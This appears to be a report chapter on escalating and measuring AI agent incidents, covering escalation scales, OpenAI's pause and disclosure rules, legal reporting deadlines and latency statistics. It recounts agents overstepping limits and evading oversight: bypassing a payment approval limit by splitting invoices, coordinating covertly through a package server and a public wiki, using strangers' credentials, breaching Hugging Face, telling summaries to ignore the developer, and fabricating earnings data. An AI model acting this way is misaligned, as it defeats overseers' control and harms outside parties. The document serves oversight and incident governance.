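Like the owner of a monitor, this person needs the power to stop the agent. That power is easier to grant if the company has prepared partial stops. The furniture maker, for example, could have its agent prepare payments for a person to release instead of paying invoices itself, which would slow the purchasing department without closing it. An owner whose only option is to shut everything off will hesitate, and may be right to. Restarting the agent should require a second person's agreement.

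Finally, the organisation must have a rule that sends certain cases to a director, whether or not any manager thinks the director needs to know. The scale below is an example for the furniture maker, not a standard. All its time limits start when the report arrives.

| Level | What puts a case here | Who must be told | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent broke a company rule once, with no control bypassed and no outsider affected | Compliance officer | 5 working days |
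| 2 | The agent got round an approval or access limit, or repeated a level 1 breach | Finance director | 1 working day |
| | | Chair of the audit committee | 1 week |
| 3 | The agent may have broken a law, cost an outsider money or data, or hidden what it did | Chief executive and chair of the audit committee | 24 hours |
| 4 | Serious harm is under way, or nobody can stop the agent | Chief executive | 1 hour |
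| | | Every director | 4 hours |

The timber invoice would have been a level 2 case from the start, because the agent bypassed the approval limit. The finance director would have heard by 12 March instead of 26 March, and the committee's chair by 18 March instead of 2 April. Most of that gain comes from starting the time limits when the report arrives. If they started when the compliance officer classed the events as an incident, a note could lie unread for 13 days without anyone missing a deadline.

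The scale has no minimum amount of money because an agent that splits payments to stay under one limit may well stay under a reporting threshold too.

A scale like this can also produce too many calls. If the committee's chair gets a call every week about something that turns out to be nothing, the chair will stop paying attention, so someone should review the levels after the first year. Anyone should be able to raise a case's level, but only someone outside the team that built the system should be able to lower it, and they should do so in writing. Internal audit can then reread a sample of the cases that were downgraded or left at level 1. If several should have been rated higher, the problem is the triage rather than the staff's willingness to report.

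### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under rules OpenAI published in August, severe alerts, such as one that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, page security and research staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment at once. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Responders must now stop a run unless someone can prove that nothing is wrong, whereas previously someone had to justify interrupting a run that colleagues were waiting on. After the alert of 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Under the current rule, OpenAI would have expected a pause within half an hour.

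The alert of 27 June is a harder test. The responders knew it was correct, but they misjudged how much it mattered and let the run continue. The new rule would take that judgement away from them, because they couldn't show a correct alert to be false, but only if the alert counted as severe. The rule also covers only alerts from the monitors that read agents' reasoning, and the June alert came from a network security tool. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI defines severity, which it was still working out in August.

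OpenAI's planned definitions look promising. They list behaviours that must trigger escalation, including attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and getting round another company's security controls. The list would have covered the message board that an internal team saw in late May. The plan covers what employees notice as well as what monitors flag. It also says that OpenAI will specify which teams must join a response, and who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. For training runs, OpenAI is setting thresholds that separate misbehaviour it must contain immediately from misbehaviour it can correct during the run or before the next one.

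The board hardly appears in these procedures. Under the incident section of OpenAI's governance framework, incidents are reported to "appropriate internal teams" and, where the law requires it, to outside authorities. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices in general, but neither document sets a severity level at which someone must call a director. It would help a lot if the committee were told within a week whenever responders decide not to pause after a severe alert, and given their reasons.

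OpenAI also keeps a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, so someone has to choose one plan or both before anyone understands the event. On 5 July its leaders saw only a compromised server. The August plan is meant to bring alignment, safety and security specialists into the same response.

The risk management framework that xAI published in August 2025 is more direct about what to do but vaguer about who does it. If there were an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, including loss of control, xAI would notify law enforcement and cut off the user accounts involved. It would also temporarily shut the system down completely if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. A review would follow. The written commitment to full shutdown is useful, but the document has no levels for less serious incidents and no equivalent of the 30 minutes,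 so it would give little help to an engineer who found agents leaving each other notes.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

The 30-minute rule covers stopping an agent. On 16 September, after the wiki incident became public, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* added a procedure for deciding what to tell people outside the company.

Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams review. The case then goes onto one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

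| Track | When OpenAI says it will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed period |

The slowest track is generally for complex cases that involve other organisations. OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal duties and the need to let others fix a flaw can delay the details. These reasons are sensible, but the firm deadlines then apply to cases that stayed inside OpenAI, while the company could take as long as it liked over a case like the German wiki.

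An OpenAI employee who thinks the company should publish a case and is overruled can appeal to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders that makes recommendations to management, and then to senior leadership. This is better than no appeal, but everyone who hears the appeal works for the company, and the last appeal is to the executives, who have the most to lose from an embarrassing disclosure.

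The main criticism of the framework is that OpenAI alone selects the cases. Outsiders can see the six reports that came with the framework but not what else employees flagged. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be compulsory because AI developers hold nearly all the early evidence of danger and have the least incentive to report it.

OpenAI replies that no common standard exists, so it has published its reports voluntarily. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its reports would inform shared standards and regulation. OpenAI also says that it leans towards publishing when it is unsure how significant a case is, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

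The first reports give this reply some support. Several describe unflattering incidents that nobody outside seems to have been asking about, and a company that wanted only to look good would not have chosen them. An unreleased model wrote instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. Another searched public code for exposed access keys, tried disposable email addresses, and made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public websites after being told to use only local files.

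Still, the earliest of the six events dates from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI published it. OpenAI's board could answer much of the criticism by asking for a quarterly list of every case that staff flagged and the company did not publish, with a one-line reason for each. This would take a few hours' work and wouldn't reveal anything to competitors.

### A test of escalation criteria

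Written criteria can look thorough and still miss the cases they are meant to catch. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria and applied them to ten documented incidents. Their scheme was for governments, so "escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means the case needs no international response.

An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the case falls outside the scheme's scope. The assessor escalates three kinds of event to the highest level immediately, even if no harm has followed yet: a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control. For other incidents, the assessor checks whether the cause is shared with earlier ones and rates the severity of the harm on a five-level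 scale. The assessor also checks whether the incident is spreading across borders, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether it was a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere.

Five incidents were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The criteria worked well on sudden, serious events such as an espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding agent. One of the two alerts concerned a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

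The paper's abstract singles out two causes of under-detection, one of which is that current rules judge each incident separately. At its peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, and millions of them 4 or 5, but California's SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together. EU rules on digital resilience in finance require banks to combine incidents that share a root cause. The sample scale for the furniture maker also counts repeats, because each split invoice on its own looks like a minor payment problem.

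The other cause is that the rules require a distinct event even when the harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This has no start date or end, so it would never trigger a criterion that requires a distinct event, and would permanently trigger one that requires only the presence of harm. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud losses, and escalating when the rate moves outside it.

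A small version would suit the lender. Suppose its agents send 20,000 letters a week and about 6 contain a wrong balance. Six wrong letters don't justify calling a director, but the lender could escalate any week with 12 or more. If errors occur independently, chance alone would produce such a week about once a year, which is tolerable. If the true error rate doubled, each week would have a slightly better than even chance of reaching 12, so the lender would probably find out within two or three weeks.

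The body of the paper identifies two more faults in reporting rules. Some rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, but a developer that detects the theft of its model weights will probably never see what the thief does with them. Others set thresholds that are too vague or too high. The EU AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" without giving a measure that a developer could check, while SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion are easy to check but exclude nearly all incidents.

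Ten cases are too few to show how often any set of criteria fails, and the same people designed and applied these criteria. The results also depend more on judgement than the flow chart suggests. Gomez and colleagues class the Grok images and the psychological harm as "escalate" because of their combined severity across categories, yet report that neither reached level 4 in any single category by the scale's numerical descriptions.

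A company should also adapt the criteria before using them. One case was an allegation that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations by a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case was excluded at the start because AI had not caused the shooting, but OpenAI's directors would surely have wanted to hear about it the same day.

### Legal deadlines

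Four sets of rules give AI companies a fixed time to tell a public authority about the gravest incidents.

| Rule | Who must report | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
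| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Becoming aware of the incident | August 2026 on paper, but see below |

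Article 73 depends on the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets credit. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone those rules until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 applies to few systems. The voluntary Code of Practice is based on duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

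The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, warns that reports will be unreliable if companies must give the root cause by a short deadline. The EU rules largely meet this objection. Article 73 allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and finish it later. Under the code, providers send a brief initial report, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. A company can therefore meet the first deadline by reporting that its agents got into another company's servers and that it doesn't yet know how.

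The code's reporting periods start when the provider becomes aware of the wrongful action, The Next Web notes, and none of the other deadlines runs from the action itself either. If an agent broke into a hospital's network in March and nobody noticed until September, a report that same week would be on time. This is fair in that nobody can report what they don't know, but it also means that a company with poor monitoring has fewer deadlines to meet than one with good monitoring.

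### Whose knowledge counts

A company becomes aware of something only through its people, so a rule that takes effect when a company becomes aware must refer to some person's awareness. SB 53 doesn't define "discovery", so that person could be the engineer who first saw something odd, the compliance officer who recognised what it was, or the executive who heard about it later.

The choice of whose knowledge counts as the company's can decide whether a report is late. The furniture maker told its outside auditor on 9 April. If it had been required to do so within 15 days of knowing about the incident, the deadline would have depended on that choice. Counting from 11 March, when the clerk saw the payments, the deadline would have been 26 March and the notice two weeks late. Counting from 24 March, when the compliance officer recognised the incident, the notice would have been one day late.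 If only the finance director's knowledge counted, the deadline would have been 10 April and the notice one day early.

Under long-standing American rules on medical devices, a manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The 30 days begin when the manufacturer becomes aware of the information, which section 803.3 of the regulation defines as when *any* of its employees does. If a surgeon tells a sales representative that a pump failed during an operation, the 30 days begin then, whether or not the representative tells anyone.

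A stricter deadline of five working days applies when an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Recognising such an event takes some expertise, so for this deadline the regulation counts the knowledge of employees who supervise people with regulatory, scientific or technical responsibilities, or whose own duties include collecting and reporting adverse events. A separate test for hospitals counts what their medical staff know, including formally affiliated staff who are not employees.

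This division would suit AI fairly well. Some facts need no interpretation, such as that an agent reached the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to have no connection. Any employee's knowledge of such a fact could count as the company's. It takes judgement to decide whether an agent's deception has materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which is a condition SB 53 sets for one kind of incident. It would be harsh to start the reporting period because a junior researcher had seen the transcript and not recognised a problem.

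An any-employee rule makes the company bear the consequences of slow internal reporting, which only the company can speed up. Under such a rule for sandbox breaches, OpenAI's reporting clock would have started around 26 May, when an internal team saw agents using forbidden internet access. If the rule counted only what the leaders of incident response knew, the clock would have started on 5 July at the earliest. The choice of rule makes no difference for the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have connected its agents with the breach before 20 July.

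One objection is that the company would have to file many pointless reports or argue about which sightings counted, because researchers at an AI laboratory see models misbehave far more often than a pump manufacturer's staff hear of a death. Another is that employees might avoid looking closely at a strange transcript if looking could put their employer in breach of the law. Requiring reports only for a narrow list of plain facts would limit both problems.

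Even the medical rule leaves a gap when monitoring is automated. If a monitor raises an alert and no one opens it for a month, no employee knows about the problem, so a company could postpone its deadlines by leaving alerts unread. Regulators could close the gap by treating a severe alert as known to the company once the system delivers it to the person on duty.

The reporting deadline in Article 73 of the AI Act runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of a serious incident. The Act separately requires deployers to inform the provider immediately when they identify one. If an employee of the lender notices the harm and tells nobody at the supplier, the supplier may have to argue about a deadline it didn't know had begun. A contract requiring each side to tell the other within a day would avoid that argument.

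Until regulators or courts give more guidance, a company does best to assume the strictest reading. It can record when any employee first noticed a possible problem and count every deadline from then. Its lawyers can still argue for a later start date if they need one.

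## Which times to record, and what latency they give

The day an employee first noticed something can determine a legal deadline, but it doesn't show how long the problem had already lasted or how long the news then took to reach a director. To work out both, an organisation needs to record eight points in time for each incident. The dates below come from the furniture maker's split-invoice case, with one invented addition: on 25 March the compliance officer switched the agent to preparing payments for a person to release.

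| Symbol | Time | What counts | Furniture maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | Onset | The first wrongful action in the incident | 2 March |
| t₁ | First stored trace | The earliest surviving record, read or unread | 2 March |
| t₂ | First human sight | Any person sees any part of it | 11 March |
| t₃ | Recognition | A responsible person first classes the events as an incident | 24 March |
| t₄ | First overseer told | A senior officer or director hears of it | 26 March |
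| t₅ | Containment | The wrongful actions have ended and cannot resume | 25 March |
| t₆ | Board told | A director hears of it | 2 April |
| t₇ | Outsiders told | An injured party, auditor, regulator or the public hears of it from the organisation | 9 April |

Subtracting one time from another gives intervals that point to different failures.

| Interval | Formula | Furniture maker | What a long one suggests |
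|---|---|---|---|
| Time without a record | t₁ − t₀ | 0 days | Missing logs |
| Time unseen | t₂ − t₀ | 9 days | Weak monitoring |
| Time from sight to recognition | t₃ − t₂ | 13 days | Failure to understand |
| **Detection latency** | t₃ − t₀ | 22 days | Weak monitoring or failure to understand |
| Time from recognition to overseer | t₄ − t₃ | 2 days | Failure to pass on |
| **Escalation latency** | t₄ − t₂ | 15 days | Failure to understand or to pass on |
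| Time to contain | t₅ − t₃ | 1 day | No power or means to stop the agent |
| Time from overseer to board | t₆ − t₄ | 7 days | Officers holding news back |
| Time to outside notice | t₇ − t₃ | 16 days | Slow or reluctant disclosure |

Detection latency and escalation latency overlap because both include the 13 days between the clerk's note and the compliance officer's decision. Adding them gives 37 days, although only 24 passed between the first split payment and the call to the finance director. A board paper should show the short intervals as well as the two totals.

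Those 13 days could have passed because the clerk did not understand the payments or because the note lay unread, and here both were true. A company that also records when a report arrives and when someone opens it can separate the two delays.

The times don't always come in this order, so a negative interval can be correct. OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board about two weeks before its incident leaders understood what it was for, and Hugging Face knew of its breach before OpenAI did.

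### The OpenAI dates

OpenAI gave the times of the main events to the minute, so anyone can redo the calculations. The table shows the number of calendar days from five possible onsets to three moments when the company could be said to have found out.

| Possible onset | To 27 June, when responders found the message board | To 5 July, when responders opened a security incident | To 19 July, when an alert went off |
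|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April: an agent writes its first file to the package server | 68 | 76 | 90 |
| 8 May: an agent tries and fails to reach the internet | 50 | 58 | 72 |
| 12 May: first unauthorised message | 46 | 54 | 68 |
| 26 May: first unintended internet access through the package server | 32 | 40 | 54 |
| 11 July: first breach of Hugging Face's systems | – | – | 8 |

The alert of 19 July is the natural end point for the whole affair, because the investigation that followed uncovered the rest. But an alert is not recognition, and OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face only on 20 July, so a latency of nine days is more accurate for the breach than eight. For the narrower incident of the package server, the end point is 5 July, when responders recognised that someone or something had compromised it. Agents had taken administrator control of the server on 26 June, which also gives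 a latency of nine days.

Of the 68 days from the first message, about 14 passed before an internal team saw message-board activity around 26 May, and the other 54 came after. Roughly four-fifths of the delay therefore arose because people did not understand what the team had seen or did not pass it on. A monitor that caught the first message within an hour would have saved only about 14 days if people had then responded as they did in late May.

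Escalation latency is harder to calculate, because OpenAI has not published when an overseer first heard. In its disclosure dated 21 July, OpenAI wrote that it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee therefore heard at most 56 days after the May sighting, or 59 days if OpenAI added that sentence later and the committee first heard on 24 July.

The date of containment is also open to argument. Responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert. By 23 July staff reported that all work with that family of experimental models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version that was still in light use. The time to contain was therefore either a few hours or ten days. The later date is safer to report, because a system can act for as long as it is running.

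The first successful posts on the German wiki appeared on 24 May. The apparent first visit by someone at OpenAI came 28 days later, on 21 June, and the incident became public knowledge on 4 September, 103 days after the first posts. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, adds that the wiki's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, 19 days before anyone at OpenAI is known to have looked. A last flurry of edits came on 1 and 2 July, so whatever stopped the agents on 22 June may not have stopped all of them.

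Neither 28 nor 103 days is strictly a detection latency, because nobody has published a date on which a responsible person at OpenAI first classed the wiki as an incident. OpenAI treated it as a research matter. In a board paper, the entry for recognition should read "none known", because a blank would look like a clerical omission.

### Which onset to use, and who should choose it

OpenAI's list of key events contains at least ten "firsts" before July, from the first file to the first use of a home-made relay. If onset means the first wrongful action, the best choice is 8 May, which is not on the list and gives a latency of 72 days. The April file is a weaker choice, because counting from it could mean blaming staff for missing something harmless.

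Measuring latency from an early onset also means that a more thorough investigation can produce a longer latency. OpenAI's figure could grow from 68 to 90 days only because the company searched its records far enough back to find the April file. So a company that rewards managers for short latencies will tend to get shallow investigations.

The building team has an interest in reporting a latency of eight days rather than 72, and the board has the opposite interest. Both figures are arithmetically correct. The period that OpenAI set for the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues began on 7 July, and taking that day as the onset would give a latency of 12 days.

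Whoever sets the boundaries of an incident also influences its onset time. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This is reasonable if the incident is defined as a break-in, but if it is defined as agents in training communicating without permission, the wiki and the package server are part of the same incident.

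The compliance officer or internal audit should therefore set the boundary and the onset, using evidence from the builders. The builders can add a written objection, which the board should see.

A single onset will still mislead somebody, so the board should get two:

- **The earliest precursor** is the earliest known action that broke a rule or went beyond the task and that used the same weakness, or led to the later events.
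- **The first serious harm** is the first action that reaches a severity level the organisation fixed in advance.

For the events that ended at Hugging Face, the alert came 72 days after the first of these dates and 8 days after the second. The 64 days between the two dates were the time available to prevent the breach. For the last 46 of those days, somebody at OpenAI had already seen the agents misbehaving. People needed to act on what they had seen, whereas an incident with no precursor would call for stronger barriers or faster shutdown.

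Organisations need to set the threshold for serious harm in advance because people can easily disagree about it afterwards. On 26 May, agents used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a relay program there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the breach in July, but the owners of those accounts might well consider it serious, which would make the latency 54 days.

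### Gradual, repeated and redated conduct

Some misconduct has no single start date because it becomes more frequent over time. During one training run behind the July model, OpenAI found that the more serious kind of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply while the overall rate stayed fairly level. In such cases an investigator can at best date the change in the rate, usually as a range. Suppose the lender's staff realise in week 14 that too many letters contain wrong balances, and the records show that the error rate doubled between weeks 9 and 11. The latency is then three to five weeks, and the board should see both ends of the range.

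Counting repeated small acts as separate incidents shortens the average detection latency. Suppose the furniture maker's agent split its twelve invoices, one every second day from 2 to 24 March, and the splits were all recognised on 24 March. The latency is 22 days if they count as one incident. If they count as twelve, the latencies are 22, 20, 18 and so on down to 0, with an average of 11 days, so the company appears twice as fast although only the counting has changed. Acts with the same cause should count as one incident, at least until someone has repaired the cause and checked that the repair works.

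Later investigation often changes the onset date. OpenAI mentioned nothing from May in its first disclosure, on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that OpenAI executives had traced the agents' notes to one another back to May, and the April file appeared in the technical report three weeks later. The latency calculated after each account would have risen from days to more than two months, and then to 90 days. Similarly, five days after the wiki story broke, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites, with activity before and after the period first described.

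New evidence usually moves an onset earlier, so latency should be given as a minimum, such as "at least 68 days". The organisation should keep each version of the onset date, with the evidence for it and the name of the person who changed it, and correct any figure the board has already seen. Otherwise the board could mistake a revised onset for a new failure, or never learn of the revision.

Public databases are a poor substitute for the organisation's own records. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page dates the wiki incident to 24 May 2026, which matches the first successful posts, but two machine-written summaries of the same events are wrong by years. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the events in spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has them starting in May 2023, which would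 give a latency of more than three years.

### Counting actions as well as days

The furniture maker's agent split twelve invoices in the 22 days before anyone recognised the problem. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents from a period of four and a half days, or about 163 an hour, according to the passage skybrian quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The furniture maker's latency was longer in days, but it had far less to clean up.

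Measuring latency in days can also obscure when the harm happened. Willison dates about 13,000 of the 15,000 or more wiki edits to the week that began on 16 June. If someone at OpenAI had looked at the site on 15 June and stopped the agents, the latency would have fallen by only about a fifth, from 28 days to 22, but the agents would not have made most of the edits.

The damage at Hugging Face came early, when the agents went from running code on one part of its systems to administrative control across several server clusters in under 13 hours. A team that reviewed its alerts once a day could have missed the whole escalation. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face then cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The last six days of OpenAI's latency did not add to the intrusion there, although agents attacked OpenAI's own network during those days.

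Every incident record should therefore include two counts as well as the dates: the number of wrongful actions between onset and recognition (t₀ to t₃), and the number between recognition and containment (t₃ to t₅). The second count matters because a fast agent can do a lot after someone has noticed it, as OpenAI's agents did in the hours after the alert of 19 July.

Where possible, the count should use a unit an overseer can picture, such as customers overcharged, dollars paid or files deleted. Hugging Face grouped its 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, while OpenAI counted 41 affected servers and four private code repositories. Many of the 17,600 actions were small technical steps, and an agent that takes more steps to do the same damage isn't necessarily worse.

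An organisation can also use a count to set a target for monitoring. If an agent can commit r wrongful actions an hour and the organisation can tolerate N, it has to find and stop the agent within N ÷ r hours. The lender's agents send 20,000 letters in a 40-hour week, or 500 an hour. If a faulty template put a wrong balance in every letter, and the lender could cope with correcting 1,000 of them, it would have two hours to find the fault and stop the letters. Committees and most compliance departments can't act that fast, so the lender would need an automatic stop.

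### Dwell time and the duration of fraud

Computer security and accounting have measured similar delays for years, and a director will naturally ask how an AI incident compares.

| Measure | Starts | Ends | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | The intruder's first known access | Somebody detects the intruder | 14 days |
| Duration of a fraud | The first fraudulent act | Somebody detects the fraud | 12 months |
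| Detection latency for AI systems | The first wrongful action | A responsible person classes the events as an incident | None published |

The figure for dwell time comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on break-ins that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. The median was 11 days a year earlier. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to a subset of intruders who hide for longer, often in network-edge equipment that keeps few logs. Endigest gives 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get IT jobs under false identities.

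The figure for fraud comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) of 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median duration was 12 months, compared with 18 months in the 2014 edition described by PropertyCasualty360 (2014). According to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026), a third of the frauds lasted less than six months and 5% lasted more than five years. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that ran longer than five years. The ACFE study also has separate chapters on the duration and velocity of schemes.

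OpenAI's 68 days can't be soundly compared with these medians, although it is almost five times the median for hacking and much shorter than the median for fraud. It is one case, while each median summarises many. The samples also differ. Mandiant's covers break-ins serious enough for someone to call in specialists, and the fraud examiners' covers cases that one of their members investigated. Neither sample includes cases that nobody has discovered.

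The wrongdoers behind these figures also behave differently, which affects how soon they are found. A ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands payment, which lowers Mandiant's median dwell time. An embezzler wants the scheme to last for years and works to hide it. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test, wrote down what they were doing and made no great effort to avoid human reviewers, so their activity should have been easier to find than a ransomware gang's or an embezzler's.

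Mandiant's measure also stops at a different point, once anyone spots the break-in, whereas detection latency runs until a responsible person understands that there is an incident. If detection latency stopped when anyone first saw the incident, OpenAI's figure would fall from 68 days to about 14, the same as Mandiant's median, even though that sighting led to nothing useful.

A fairer comparison uses the part of the OpenAI case that most resembles a break-in. Agents gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and responders opened an incident on 5 July, a dwell time of nine days. A security team that measured only dwell time could have told the board that it had beaten the industry median, although by then the agents had been leaving each other messages for 54 days.

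## Estimating latency when some incidents are still undiscovered

An organisation can calculate latency only for incidents it has discovered. At the end of a quarter, some wrongful actions that began in that quarter are still undiscovered, and they are mostly the ones that take longest to find. The average latency of the known incidents is therefore too low, even if every recorded date is correct.

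Statisticians call this problem right truncation, meaning that a case enters the data only if its delay ended before the day of counting. Much of the work on it dates from the 1980s, when reports of AIDS cases could take years to reach the American health authorities. Harris, in *Delay in Reporting Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, estimated that physicians had diagnosed 42,670 cases by the end of March 1987, when the official count was 33,350.

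### How the average goes wrong

Suppose incidents start at a steady rate over 90 days and take 60 days to discover on average. Suppose also that the delays follow an exponential distribution, so an undiscovered incident has the same chance of being discovered each day, however old it is.

On day 90, the company has found an incident of age a with probability 1 − e^(−a/60). Ages range evenly from 0 to 90 days, and averaging the probability over them gives the share found:

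1 − (60/90) × (1 − e^(−90/60)) ≈ 0.48

An incident that takes x days to discover is among these only if it began in the first 90 − x days. One that takes 10 days has an 8 in 9 chance of being there, and one that takes 80 days has a 1 in 9 chance. Weighting each delay by this chance gives the average delay of the known incidents, with both integrals running from 0 to 90:

∫ x(90 − x)e^(−x/60) dx ÷ ∫ (90 − x)e^(−x/60) dx ≈ 60,686 ÷ 2,603 ≈ 23 days

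Out of 100 incidents, the company would know of 48 and report an average latency of 23 days. The other 52 would take about 94 days on average to discover. The average for known incidents also barely changes when detection gets worse.

| True average delay | Share found by day 90 | Average delay of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 68% | 18 days |
| 60 days | 48% | 23 days |
| 120 days | 30% | 26 days |
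| 180 days | 21% | 28 days |

If detection slowed from 60 days to 120, the latency reported to the board would rise by three days. With delays of this kind, the reported latency could never exceed 30 days.

Errors like this have had practical consequences. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite an estimate of the average time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms in early 2020. It was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. The lower figure implied that a 10-day quarantine would catch 99% of cases, while the higher figure implied that 14 days were needed.

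This problem affects escalation latency less, because it is measured from something a person has already seen. If a report has been in the register for 20 days without reaching an overseer, the company knows the delay is at least 20 days. Statisticians call such a delay censored, and standard methods can handle it. But if the company leaves open reports out of its average, the figure will be too low, for the same reason as before.

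### Grouping by onset and waiting

The simplest remedy is to group incidents by the quarter in which they began and wait before judging each quarter. In the worked example, this would change the picture of the first 90 days as follows.

| Day of counting | Share found | Average delay of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 48% | 23 days |
| 180 | 88% | 44 days |
| 270 | 97% | 54 days |

A real company doesn't know its true average latency in advance, so it has to track an old quarter's figures until they stop changing. It can compare quarters sooner by using only what it knew a fixed time after each one ended, such as 90 days.

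Grouping incidents by discovery date, the order in which the register usually lists them, gives misleading latency estimates when AI use is growing. Suppose the number of incidents caused by the lender's agents doubles every 90 days. Most incidents are then recent, so quick finds are overrepresented among the discoveries in any given week, and the average delay for those discoveries is 41 days instead of 60. If the lender later retires the agents, only slow discoveries remain, and latency seems to get worse even though detection has not changed. For this reason, Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping by the date of the first event, which here is the incident itself.

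### Estimators for right-truncated delays

A board may not want to wait nine months for a figure. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, developed a method that also uses recent cases. They studied people infected through blood transfusions, who entered the data only if they developed AIDS within a certain period. Their method works backwards from the longest delay. The table below applies it to invented incidents, counted at the end of March.

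| Month of onset | Found in the same month | Found one month later | Found two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| February | 4 | 2 | Not yet possible |
| March | 4 | Not yet possible | Not yet possible |

Only January's incidents are old enough to have taken two months to discover. Four of the ten did, so 60% took one month or less. Two-thirds (8) of the 12 incidents from January and February that took one month or less were discovered in the month they began. Multiplying 60% by two-thirds gives an estimated 40% of incidents discovered in the same month. A simple count of the 20 known incidents would put that share at 60% (12 of 20) and the average delay at 0.6 months instead of 1.0.

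*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the general formula. Let D_j be the number of incidents with a delay of j. Let M_j be the number with a delay of j or less, counting only incidents old enough for a delay of j to have shown up. The estimated share with a delay of t or less is the product of (1 − D_j/M_j) over every j greater than t.

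We can use the same shares to correct the number of incidents. The company knows of 10 from January, 6 from February and 4 from March, which looks like an improvement. Dividing each count by the share that should be known by now (100%, 60% and 40%) gives an estimate of 10 for every month. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, corrected American data in a similar way and found that an apparent decline in cyber incidents since 2016 was a rise. When they checked their corrections against the next year's reports, some were too low and others too high, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

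Two other early papers extended the method to compare groups. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991) set out regression models for this in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*. Brookmeyer and Liao (1990) found in *The analysis of delays in disease reporting* that AIDS reports arrived fastest from the Northeast of the United States and slowest from the South. A company with enough incidents could compare departments or suppliers in the same way.

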